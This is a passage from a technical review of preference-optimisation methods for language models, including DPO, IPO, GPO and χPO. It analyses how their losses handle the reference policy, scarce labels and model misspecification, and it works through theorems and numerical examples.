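All twelve entries would be 1 if training continued forever. Each value of the loss corresponds to one value of $u$, and when β is large, a small change in the policy's odds is enough to reach that $u$. The gradient therefore becomes small while the policy is still near the reference.

This regularisation is fragile because it depends on when and how training stops. If training runs for a fixed number of steps instead of to a fixed loss, β can have the opposite effect. At the first step, the slope of the loss with respect to the policy's log-odds has magnitude β/2, so plain gradient descent initially moves the policy further when β is larger. Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, cancels much of this effect. If a value of β kept one model close to its reference, that is only weak evidence that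 it will do the same with a different learning rate or a longer run.

In an appendix to the preprint, Hu and colleagues rewrite DPO's loss in a way that clarifies what the reference is doing under these conditions. Up to a constant, the loss on a pair is

$$\log(\gamma+\omega),\qquad \gamma=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right)^{\beta},\quad \omega=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

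They compare γ to a noise level in robust statistics, because it is large when the reference favours the wrong response. The remaining pressure on $\log\omega$ is $\omega/(\gamma+\omega)$. Suppose β=1 and the policy already favours the preferred response by 10 to 1. If the reference favours it by 4 to 1, the pressure is 0.29. If the reference favours the rejected response by 4 to 1, the pressure is 0.02. So how much the pressure fades depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, not on how good the policy has become.

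A model can therefore remove most of DPO's loss and still favour the rejected response. If the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.05 and training raises it to 0.2, the loss at β=1 falls from 0.693 to 0.191, yet the model still gives the rejected response four times out of five. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, cite a consistent finding by Chen and colleagues (2024) that DPO and similar methods often improve preference accuracy only modestly. Wills and colleagues suggest that the reference's influence may be part of the reason. If so, DPO on scarce data sometimes leaves the model too close to its reference, even though DPO's theoretical optimum does not depend on the reference.

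Another 2024 paper, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, uses the gradient of the loss to explain why DPO is sensitive to the quality of the fine-tuned starting model. If we treat the two responses' probabilities as free variables, the loss has a slope proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y_w)$ in one and $1/\pi_\theta(y_l)$ in the other. When the preferred response is four times as probable as the rejected one, the push to lower the rejected probability is four times as strong as the push to raise the preferred one. The paper presents only the theory and leaves experiments to later work. The asymmetry depends on the choice of variables, because the gradient has equal magnitude in the two *log*-probabilities, which are closer to what a network adjusts.

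Direct evidence on β in language models is harder to interpret. In Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment, the labels came from a classifier that always judges the same pair the same way. Preferences were therefore unanimous, and an unconstrained optimum would have been the same at every β they tried. DPO's policies still differed in their KL divergence from the reference, but these differences reflect both β and the amount of training, so they don't isolate the effect of β. For one comparison, Hu and colleagues used the best DPO settings reported by Meng and colleagues (2024), with β at 0.05. Searching for the best β is worthwhile only because training stops short of the optimum.

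Shared parameters can also restore the regularisation, in a more principled way, because a network can't adjust its answer to each prompt separately. Suppose it must treat 1,000 similar prompts identically, and each has one label, 800 for A and 200 for B. The loss is then the same as for a single prompt with a known 80% preference, so the optimum is finite again.

But this only restores the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF, which still fails to leave a good reference unchanged. It also works only while the network can't memorise individual labels. If training goes on long enough, a model large enough to distinguish the thousand prompts can lower the loss further by answering A on 800 of them and B on the other 200.

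### Constraints separate DPO from RLHF

Early stopping and similar methods keep DPO from reaching its degenerate optimum, but they also undermine the argument that DPO is a simpler form of RLHF, because that argument depends on the policy being unrestricted. Hu and colleagues prove in their preprint that, once training restricts the policy to some set, the best policy in that set for DPO's loss can differ from the best one for the RLHF objective, even if RLHF has a perfect reward model.

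Their proof uses a prompt with two responses, a uniform reference policy and β=1. The preference-matching policy $\pi^*$ is then optimal for both methods. But up to constants, RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, while DPO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Both divergences are zero at $\pi^*$, so the direction doesn't matter if the policy can reach $\pi^*$. If it can't, the two methods produce different approximations to it.

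For instance, suppose a model can't distinguish two prompts and has to give A the same probability on both. People prefer A to B 99% of the time on one prompt and 50% of the time on the other. DPO's optimum is the average of the two probabilities, 0.745. RLHF's is the average of the two log-odds, which gives a probability of 0.909. RLHF gives B less probability because its direction of the KL divergence penalises a policy less for giving little probability to a response that some people want.

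RLHF's policy does better on the RLHF objective, but DPO's 0.745 is the share of comparisons that A wins across the two prompts, so a developer who wants the model to reflect how people split might well prefer DPO's result. The difference between the methods doesn't by itself count against DPO, but it does mean that developers can't justify DPO's result under constraints by pointing out that RLHF's would be optimal.

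Hu and colleagues also tested the equivalence numerically. They used three responses with preference-matching probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a reference policy that gave them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. They trained one policy with DPO and another on the RLHF objective with the true reward, both at β=0.1, and added the same penalty, $\alpha\|\pi_\theta\|_2^2$, to both losses as a stand-in for weight decay. When α was zero, the two policies were almost the same, as the theory predicts. The distance between them grew considerably as α increased.

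The test clearly shows that the equivalence breaks, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the same penalty isn't equally strong relative to both losses. In the A/B example with an even reference, DPO's loss at β=0.1, as a function of the policy's log-odds, is more than 10,000 times as sharply curved around the optimum as RLHF's. The same α could therefore move RLHF's solution much further, so some of the measured distance may come from this difference in scale rather than from the direction of the KL divergence.

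Kong and colleagues address this question in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (AISTATS 2025). Hu and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that common constraints such as early stopping and weight decay can obscure the connection with RLHF that motivated DPO. They also cite it to explain why DPO models continue to reflect their reference model when trained on data with one label per pair.

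Hu and colleagues point out that DPO often works well, but developers need the countermeasures to make it work, and the derivation no longer holds once they use them. They reasonably argue that we should therefore judge DPO by how its loss behaves under realistic constraints. To illustrate how little we can conclude from the derivation, they obtain exactly the same loss from a Gaussian model unrelated to RLHF, though they say they don't believe preference data are Gaussian.

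### When the model cannot represent the optimum

A limited model can cause trouble even with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study a policy with fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, as in any real language model. Each setting of the parameters corresponds to one implicit reward function, so the policy can express only some reward functions. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO picks the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. (In statistics, a model that can't represent the truth is called misspecified.)

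The pair frequencies made no difference with an unrestricted policy and Bradley-Terry preferences, but with a restricted policy they can determine which response the model favours. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses, X, Y and Z, whose rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can only make X more likely by making Y less likely.

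Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between X and Z. People prefer X in 73% of them, and DPO matches that figure by setting θ to 1/β. At β=1, X's probability rises from 33% to 67%, while that of Y, the best response, falls to 9%. The average reward drops from 1 to about 0.85, so the model is now worse than the reference. This happens because few of the comparisons include Y, and the policy can't raise X's probability without lowering Y's.

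This happens only when some pairs are compared much more often than others. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ in the right direction, but it moves θ in the wrong direction once comparisons between X and Z are about 3.6 times as frequent as those for each of the other two pairs. Frequencies like that could easily arise by accident, and collecting more labels in the same proportions wouldn't help.

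RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fail like this. Its second stage could always leave the policy at the reference, so any policy it selects must have at least as high an average reward as the reference. In the example, it would make Y more likely. DPO's implicit reward is responsible for this fault. Merging the two stages forces the policy's limitations onto the reward, whereas RLHF can learn that Y is best before it optimises the policy. A real reward model has limits of its own, though, and may not be accurate.

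Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty discourages any that would alter the RLHF optimum near the reference. In the example, the allowed adjustments raise X and Y by the same amount. Adding 1.5 to both turns implicit rewards of −0.5 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0 for Z into the true rewards. The policy can express these implicit rewards, which favour Y, and the pair frequencies no longer matter. The guarantee holds when β is large, which keeps the policy close to the reference.

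Training Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse in several subjects, including history, where accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. The gap between the methods was smaller after training on MMLU-Pro questions instead, when accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

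These large differences don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's weaker results. The training data consisted of chosen and rejected responses rather than known preference probabilities, so the experiment didn't separate the effect of misspecification from that of scarce labels. The extra numbers may also have helped by fitting noise in individual labels, which would reduce the pressure on the policy to fit that noise, whether or not it was misspecified.

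Wills and colleagues distinguish three reasons why DPO may predict preferences badly. The preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the network may be too small to represent the best scores, or there may be too few comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues' example is a case of the second, and the one-label problem is an extreme case of the third.

To measure the first, Wills and colleagues add up the preference log-odds around a triangle of three responses: the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. If the log-odds are differences of scores, the scores cancel and the sum is zero. Suppose people prefer A to B at 4 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, but A to C at only 4 to 1 instead of the 12 to 1 that Bradley-Terry requires. The sum is then $\log 4+\log 3-\log 4$, or about 1.1, even though A still clearly ranks first and C last. The average squared sum over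 random triples, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the preferences fit Bradley-Terry.

They show that a larger network can make its own approximation error arbitrarily small but does not change the triangle-curl. Under some further assumptions, the triangle-curl also sets a minimum excess loss that more data or capacity cannot remove. An RLHF reward model that scores responses separately and compares the scores has the same limitation, so the implicit reward is not the cause.

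Their analysis also connects DPO's loss to how often the policy moves in the right direction, meaning that it raises the preferred response's odds relative to the reference. This rate falls short of the best achievable by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where ε is the excess loss. The bound is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees only that the rate is within 20 percentage points of the best. A policy can also move in the right direction and still mostly give the wrong answer, as the policy that went from 0.05 to 0.2 did.

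The three errors need different remedies, which can conflict. A larger network reduces misspecification, but it can memorise single labels more easily, which brings back the degenerate optimum. Wills and colleagues' finite-data guarantees apply to scores clipped to a fixed range, so no single comparison can push a score to infinity.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, another way to handle scarce data. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains a policy on each with a DPO-like loss, and combines the policies pessimistically, so that a response does well only if the policies agree on it. A response that won its only comparison by luck would appear in one subset and get little support from the policies trained on the others. The known guarantees for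 DPO require data that cover the responses of every policy it might consider, whereas PEPO's require coverage of only one policy's responses. The proof assumes the policy can be any distribution, so it doesn't cover the misspecified case. In Gopalan and colleagues' example of that case, the reference covers all three responses equally, but DPO still chooses the wrong one.

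## IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to fix DPO's fault on data with one label per pair, where β has no effect on the optimum. IPO keeps RLHF's KL-regularised objective but changes the reward. A response's reward is now its win rate, the chance that a person prefers it to a random response from the reference policy:

$$r_{\text{IPO}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

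A response counts as beating itself half the time. In the running example with the even reference, A's opponent is A half the time and B half the time, so A's reward is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. B's reward is 0.35.

### Why the bound matters

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a more general objective, which applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to each preference probability, averages the result over competing responses and subtracts the usual KL penalty. If Ψ is the log-odds and preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. IPO is named after the identity function, which it uses for Ψ.

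Log-odds put great weight on differences between preferences that are already nearly unanimous. A rise from 99% to 99.33% adds as much reward as a rise from 50% to 60%, and at 100% the reward is infinite, so no finite penalty can offset it. IPO instead uses win rates as the reward, which lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is still proportional to the reference times $\exp(r/\beta)$, so IPO can't multiply the reference's odds between two responses by more than $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at β=1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes IPO's resistance to over-optimisation to this bound.

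### From win rates to a squared loss

Write $h_\theta(y_1,y_2)=\log\rho_\theta(y_1)-\log\rho_\theta(y_2)$ for the difference between two responses' log-ratios. At the optimum,

$$h(y_1,y_2)=\frac{r_{\text{IPO}}(y_1)-r_{\text{IPO}}(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

DPO puts its version of this equation into the Bradley-Terry model. IPO fits the equation directly, by least squares.

The win rates are unknown, so Azar and colleagues replace the reward difference with a human label, which is 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 if it lost. For a particular pair, the average label doesn't generally equal the reward difference. But they prove that the squared loss with the label and the squared loss with the reward difference, each averaged over all pairs, differ only by a constant if both responses come independently from the same distribution.

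Each comparison then enters the loss twice, once in each order. One copy pulls $h_\theta(y_w,y_l)$ towards $1/\beta$ and the other pulls it towards zero, which is equivalent to a single pull towards the midpoint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(h_\theta(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Expanding the square gives $h_\theta^2-h_\theta/\beta$ plus a constant. The first term penalises any change from the reference model's odds, and the second favours the preferred response. IPO therefore already includes a version of the quadratic penalty that a developer could add to DPO's loss.

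This penalty applies only to responses that appear in the comparisons. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique if the comparisons can include every response that the reference can produce. Otherwise IPO, like DPO, does not determine the probabilities of unlabelled responses.

### The optimum for two responses

If people prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$, the average loss on the pair is

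$$p\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+(1-p)\Big(h+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $h=(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$, and therefore

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{p-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

IPO's optimum differs from DPO's only in replacing the human log-odds with $p-\tfrac12$. The table gives the probability of A when people are known to prefer it 80% of the time, and when there is only one label, which prefers A.

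| β | Known 80%: matched reference | Known 80%: even reference | One label for A: matched reference | One label for A: even reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.507 | 0.808 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.574 | 0.868 | 0.622 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

IPO fails the preservation test because it raises A's probability on the matched prompt, which should stay at 0.8. At β=1 it raises that probability less than DPO, which moves it to 0.941, but it also improves the even reference much less. IPO needs a β of about 0.216 to bring the even reference to 0.8, and at that setting it moves the matched reference to 0.941, as DPO does at β=1. For a fixed preference of 80%, the two methods have the same trade-off at different values of β.

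DPO and IPO differ more when preferences are strong. At equal β, DPO shifts the log-odds about 4 times as much as IPO for near-ties, 4.6 times as much for an 80% preference and 9.4 times as much for a 99% preference. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, DPO at β=1 produces a policy that chooses each response as often as people prefer it, at any preference strength. No single β does this for IPO. The β that matches an 80% preference gives a response a probability of only 0.906 when people prefer it 99% of the time.

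With one label per pair, every DPO entry in the table would be 1. Under IPO, β and the reference both affect the result again, but the protection against a misleading label depends on β. If B wins the single comparison, the probability of A falls from the matched reference's 0.8 to 0.708 at β=1 and to 0.026 at β=0.1.

IPO also treats a lucky win and a truly unanimous preference alike, because its target does not depend on the number of labels. Ten labels that all favour A produce the same optimum as one. If B is a harmful answer that everybody rejects, and the reference gives A and B equally often, the policy trained with IPO at β=1 still gives B 38% of the time. Lowering β would lower that share, but it would also make the policy follow single labels more closely when the two answers are nearly tied.

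*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes the related criticism that IPO aims for an implicit reward difference of ½ on every labelled pair, which is too much when the true difference is small and too little when it is large. This criticism holds when each pair has only one label. When a pair has many labels, those favouring the less popular response set the opposite target, so the average target becomes $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the share of labels favouring the more popular response.

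### Azar and colleagues' experiments

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on small problems with a fixed list of responses and no prompts. The data for the first problem contained one comparison for each pair among three responses. The first response beat the other two, and the second beat the third. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated every run with 10 random seeds. DPO converged to always giving the first response at every β they tried, while IPO kept its probability spread across the responses when β was large.

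With a uniform reference, IPO's optimum for this dataset places neighbouring responses in the ranking $1/(3\beta)$ apart in log-odds. The probabilities are therefore about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β=1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at β=0.1. IPO's loss itself keeps the probabilities spread out at large β, without early stopping.

In the second experiment, one response never wins a comparison. Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushed its probability to zero at every β, while IPO lowered it gradually as β fell. The dataset printed in the paper doesn't fit this result. It contains only two comparisons, both between the other two responses, with one win each, so neither loss would push the third response's probability up or down. The result would make sense if the third response had also lost a comparison. Azar and colleagues argue that responses that never win are common in practice, since many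 responses in a small dataset appear only once and lose.

A larger test in the paper's appendix shows how often this could happen. It sampled 1,000 comparisons among 1,000 responses, with a uniform reference and people who were indifferent between all the responses, so the correct policy was the reference itself. DPO concentrated on a few responses that happened to win and gave many losers almost no probability, even at large β. IPO stayed close to uniform when β was large, though both methods failed when it was small. In a version with 100 responses, both approached the correct policy as the number of comparisons grew from 100 to 1,000, but IPO needed far fewer. These tests favour IPO by design, because a method that learned nothing would score perfectly.

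The last experiment used preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The first of four responses beat the second 99% of the time. The second beat the third, the third beat the first, and the fourth beat each of the others, all 75% of the time. At β=0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% figure.

That explanation doesn't work for DPO's exact optimum if all pairs are equally common. In the best Bradley-Terry fit to such data, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, so the scores follow the order of the win rates. These are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, so DPO with a uniform reference should also favour the fourth response. The disagreement probably came from the comparisons sampled or from the training process. More generally, if both responses in each pair come independently from the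 same distribution, DPO and IPO rank the responses' rewards in the same order but differ in how far apart the rewards are.

The choice of sampling distribution can change how both methods rank the responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study this because IPO's optimum is an explicit function of the preferences, the reference and the sampling distribution. In the four-response example, suppose the second response made up 70% of the samples and the others 10% each. The first response would then have the highest win rate, 0.793 compared with 0.725 for the fourth, because most of its comparisons would be with the second response, which it almost always beats.

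### Steep gradients

Hu and colleagues object that training with IPO's loss can be unstable. The loss contains two terms that can be arbitrarily large, the reference model's log-odds between the two responses and the target $1/(2\beta)$. Its Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the loss changes as the policy changes, can therefore also be arbitrarily large.

The target is the more immediate problem. At the first step, the slope of the IPO loss with respect to the policy's log-odds has magnitude $1/\beta$, compared with $\beta/2$ for DPO, which gives 10 and 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$. But the algorithm in Azar and colleagues' paper multiplies the loss by $\beta$, which makes IPO's initial slope 1 at every $\beta$ and leaves the optimum unchanged. The reference's log-odds cancel the policy's at the first step, when the two are identical, and matter only if the policy later moves far from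 the reference.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a variant of the IPO loss has a finite Lipschitz constant if the reference's log-odds stay within a fixed range and the policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. For a language model, that minimum would be tiny, so the bound would be weak. A 100-token response with an average probability of one half per token has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. But the bound measures changes in probabilities, and a network adjusts something closer to log-probabilities, so a weak bound doesn't mean that training will fail.

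### Weak interpolation under wider conditions

Hu and colleagues' Proposition 3.5 shows that IPO, like DPO, has weak but not strong interpolation. The proof has the same form as the one for DPO, with win rates in place of the true rewards, so as β goes to zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is also the response with the highest true reward, because a higher reward makes a response more likely to be preferred over any given alternative.

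Win rates are finite even when preferences are unanimous, so Hu and colleagues can drop the condition they needed for DPO, and IPO still interpolates on data with one label per pair. On such data, a small β moves the policy towards the response that won the comparison, even if most people prefer the other one.

IPO would still fail at preservation and interpolate weakly without the implicit reward. Azar and colleagues point out that a developer could estimate the win rates with a separate reward model and optimise the same objective by reinforcement learning. With accurate estimates and exact optimisation, this would produce the same policies, including the move from 0.8 to 0.844 on the matched prompt. IPO removes the one-label fault but still expresses the reward through the policy's log-ratios, so that fault must come from DPO's unbounded log-odds rather than from the reparameterisation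 alone.

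## The general family of ratio-based losses

DPO and IPO fail the preservation test for the same reason: each shifts the reference's log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on how good the reference is. Hu and colleagues prove that a much larger family of losses has this fault. A loss belongs to the family if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\psi\big(\mu(\rho_\theta(y_w))-\mu(\rho_\theta(y_l)),\ \beta\big)\Big],$$

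where $\rho_\theta(y)$ is again the policy-to-reference ratio. The *link* μ is an increasing function, which in DPO and IPO is the logarithm. The function ψ turns the difference between the two transformed ratios into a loss, and β can enter it in any way. Hu and colleagues require ψ to be quasi-convex, meaning that it never rises and then falls again as its first argument increases. They call the family QPO, for quasi-convex preference optimisation. If $t$ stands for the difference, DPO uses $\psi=-\log\sigma(\beta t)$ and IPO uses $\psi=(t-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$.

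### Changing the shape of the loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, keep the logarithm and vary ψ. They treat learning from comparisons as a classification problem in which the model predicts which of two responses won. Statisticians have many loss functions for such problems, and the paper applies one of them, $f$, to $\beta h$, where $h$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. Different choices of $f$ give the GPO family, which includes DPO, IPO and several losses that nobody had used for preference training.

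The A/B example shows how much the choice of $f$ matters. The table gives the optimum at β=1 when people are known to prefer A 80% of the time. The last column gives the value of $\beta h$ that minimises the loss when the only data is one label marking A as preferred.

| Loss $f(\beta h)$ | Best $\beta h$ at 80% | Matched reference | Even reference | Best $\beta h$ with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
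| Logistic (DPO) | 1.39 | 0.941 | 0.8 | infinite |
| Savage | 1.39 | 0.941 | 0.8 | infinite |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 0.889 | 0.667 | infinite |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.6 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.6 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 1 or more |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 0.916 | 0.731 | 1 or more |

Tang and colleagues scale the squared loss so that their β is twice IPO's. The Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{\beta h})^2$, isn't convex, although they list it among convex functions. It always decreases as $h$ increases, so it still fits Hu and colleagues' wider family, and for known preferences its optimum is the same as DPO's.

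The optimum of the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-\beta h)$, doesn't depend on how strong the preference is. With the even reference and β=1, it gives A a probability of 0.731 whether people prefer A 51% or 99% of the time. With one label, the gradient is zero once $\beta h$ reaches 1, so the loss doesn't move a policy that started at the reference any further. Tang and colleagues found the same division between losses on Azar and colleagues' small test problem. The hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closer to the reference, while the others were more likely to produce a policy that always gives the same answer when preferences were unanimous.

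Tang and colleagues' version of the hinge loss belongs to this family, but the original, from the earlier method SLiC, does not. According to *RePO* (2025), SLiC compares the two responses' log-probabilities without measuring them relative to a reference model, and adds a separate regularisation term.

Near the reference, all the smooth losses in the table behave alike. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents Tang and colleagues' expansion of the loss around $\beta h=0$, which has a linear term that favours the preferred response and a quadratic term that penalises any departure from the reference. For DPO, these two terms alone give an optimal $\beta h$ of 1.2 in the 80% case, compared with the exact value of 1.39. The hinge loss has no quadratic term and relies on its corner at 1 instead. Tang and colleagues call the quadratic term *offline regularisation*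 and distinguish it from RLHF's KL penalty because it averages over responses in the dataset rather than responses that the policy generates. It therefore doesn't penalise a policy for drifting on responses outside the dataset.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with several of these losses. As training went on or β changed, quality first rose and then fell. The losses gave similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference, each with its own best β. We would expect this from the two-prompt example. With a logarithmic link, $h$ multiplies the odds on both prompts by the same factor, so any GPO loss that moves the even reference from 0.5 to 0.8 must also move the matched one from 0.8 to 0.941. The choice of $f$ only changes the β required. Apart from that, the losses differ only when prompts have preferences of different strengths or too few labels.

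### Changing the link

f-DPO keeps DPO's logistic ψ and uses $f'$ as its link, which is increasing because $f$ is convex. With a different link, the same $t$ no longer multiplies every reference's odds by the same factor. Suppose we choose β for each method so that the even reference reaches exactly 0.8. DPO then moves the matched reference to 0.941, while f-DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence moves it to 0.933. The link affects how much damage the good prompt suffers, but in this case only slightly.

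Like DPO, GPO and f-DPO produce the same policies as two-stage RLHF with a separate reward model, provided that optimisation is exact and the policy is unrestricted. Tang and colleagues prove that the minimiser of any GPO loss is also the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, for a reward fitted to the comparisons with the same $f$. For f-DPO, the corresponding objective has an f-divergence in place of the KL penalty.

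### No member preserves and improves

Hu and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that no loss in the family passes the preservation test. The formal version assumes that every prompt belongs to either the good set or the bad set, and that each has just one pair of responses that people compare. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and are never unanimous, and that at least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability. The reference equals the preference-matching policy on the good set and differs from it on the bad set. If, on the bad set, the minimiser of the loss is closer to the preference-matching policy than the reference was, it must have moved away from that policy on the good set.

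The proof is short. Because the policy can be any distribution, the loss splits into a separate problem for each prompt. If people prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$, the loss on that prompt is

$$p\,\psi(t,\beta)+(1-p)\,\psi(-t,\beta),\qquad t=\mu(\rho_\theta(y_1))-\mu(\rho_\theta(y_2)).$$

The loss depends on the policy and the reference only through $t$, so the best value of $t$ depends on $p$, ψ and β but not on the reference. When the policy equals the reference, every ratio is 1 and $t$ is zero. Preserving the reference's behaviour on the good prompt therefore requires the best $t$ to be zero, while improving the policy on the bad prompt requires it to be nonzero. Since the two prompts have the same $p$, they have the same best $t$, and no loss in the family can meet both requirements.

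The matched and even references are such a pair of prompts, and every row of the table above is an instance of the theorem. The argument requires only that the reference is already ideal on one prompt and not on the other. That ideal doesn't have to match human preferences, so the same obstacle would arise for a developer whose ideal policy gives A a probability of 0.95 whenever 80% of people prefer it.

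For ordinary losses, a stronger result than the theorem holds: performance on the good prompt falls even if there is no bad prompt. At $t=0$, the slope of the loss on a prompt is $(2p-1)\psi'(0)$. Tang and colleagues require $f'(0)$ to be negative, since otherwise the loss would not push towards the preferred response. Under that condition the slope is zero only when $p=1/2$, so the policy moves away from the reference on every other prompt, good or bad. The assumption of equal preferences is needed only for unusual choices of ψ that are flat at zero.

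Prompts on which people are evenly split have the reverse problem. If ψ is convex and $p$ is one half, then $t=0$ minimises the loss. For example, if the reference gives A a probability of 0.9 although people are indifferent between A and B, DPO and IPO leave A at 0.9 at every β, so they never correct the reference's bias towards A.

The proof assumes that the best $t$ is unique, which isn't always true. On an evenly split prompt, the hinge loss at β=1 is flat for all $t$ between −1 and 1, so its minimisers include the reference and, if the reference is only moderately bad, the preference-matching policy. This is an exception to the proof as worded, but it doesn't help preserve good behaviour, because nothing in the loss would lead training to pick the better policy.

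### No member has strong interpolation

Theorem 3.6 shows that no loss in the family can move from the reference to the preference-matching policy as regularisation weakens. Hu and colleagues write the proof for the logarithmic link. Let $B(\beta)$ be the best difference in log-ratios for some pair. The optimal odds are then

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=e^{B(\beta)}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

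If $B(\beta)$ approaches a finite limit as β falls, the final odds still depend on the reference. If $B(\beta)$ grows without bound, the reference no longer matters, but one response gets all the probability. The loss can't produce the preference-matching policy in either case, because that policy's odds are finite and don't depend on the reference.

The two-prompt example extends this argument to any continuous, strictly increasing link. Strong interpolation requires the policy to end at 0.8 on both prompts. The matched reference is already at 0.8, so its $t$ must go to zero. From the even reference, the policy must raise A's ratio to 1.6 and lower B's to 0.4, so $t$ must go to $\mu(1.6)-\mu(0.4)$, which is positive. These limits cannot both hold, because both prompts have an 80% preference and therefore the same best $t$ at every β. Both theorems follow from the fact that the best $t$ at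 a given β depends only on the preference.

This version also shows that the theorem concerns losses that must work for every reference. For a uniform reference, DPO does have strong interpolation if β falls only to 1 instead of to zero, as Hu and colleagues' definition allows, because the policy at β=1 equals the preference-matching one. This exception has little practical use because no language model is uniform over its possible responses.

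### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 3.1 shows that some damage occurs on the good set but doesn't give its size. A large β can keep the damage small, but only by also limiting the improvement on the bad set. The theorems also concern exact minimisers, while practical training stops earlier. Stopping early doesn't make the loss selective, because $t$ is zero everywhere at the first step. In the A/B example, the loss therefore starts by pushing equally hard on the good prompt and the bad one, and a short run reduces both the harm and the benefit.

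Another way to avoid Theorem 3.1 is to give each pair its own loss. ODPO, one of the methods that *AMaPO* (2025) reviews, requires the implicit reward difference between two responses to exceed a margin, set by the difference between their scores under an external reward model. The theorem doesn't cover this loss because two prompts with the same preference probability can have different margins. But the margins work against preservation. Suppose the reward model correctly scores A above B by log 4. At β=1, the optimum then gives A a probability of 0.985 from the matched reference and 0.941 from the even one. Both overshoot 0.8, and each is higher than it would be under plain DPO.

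Some margins would work. At β=1, for example, subtracting the reference's own log-odds from each pair's target produces 0.8 on both prompts. But this margin exactly cancels the reference inside the loss, so the loss is no longer a function of the ratios. EXPO takes this approach explicitly.

The remaining options keep the implicit reward and change either the link or the policy in the denominator.

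### χPO: a link that limits large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change DPO's link to deal with *overoptimisation*. A policy overoptimises when it keeps scoring better on a learned reward while its true quality falls, typically because it has moved to responses that the data hardly cover. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Their method, χPO, minimises

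$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(\rho_\theta(y_w))-\beta\phi(\rho_\theta(y_l))\big]\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

where $R$ is the largest possible true reward and the clip keeps the bracket between $-2R$ and $2R$.

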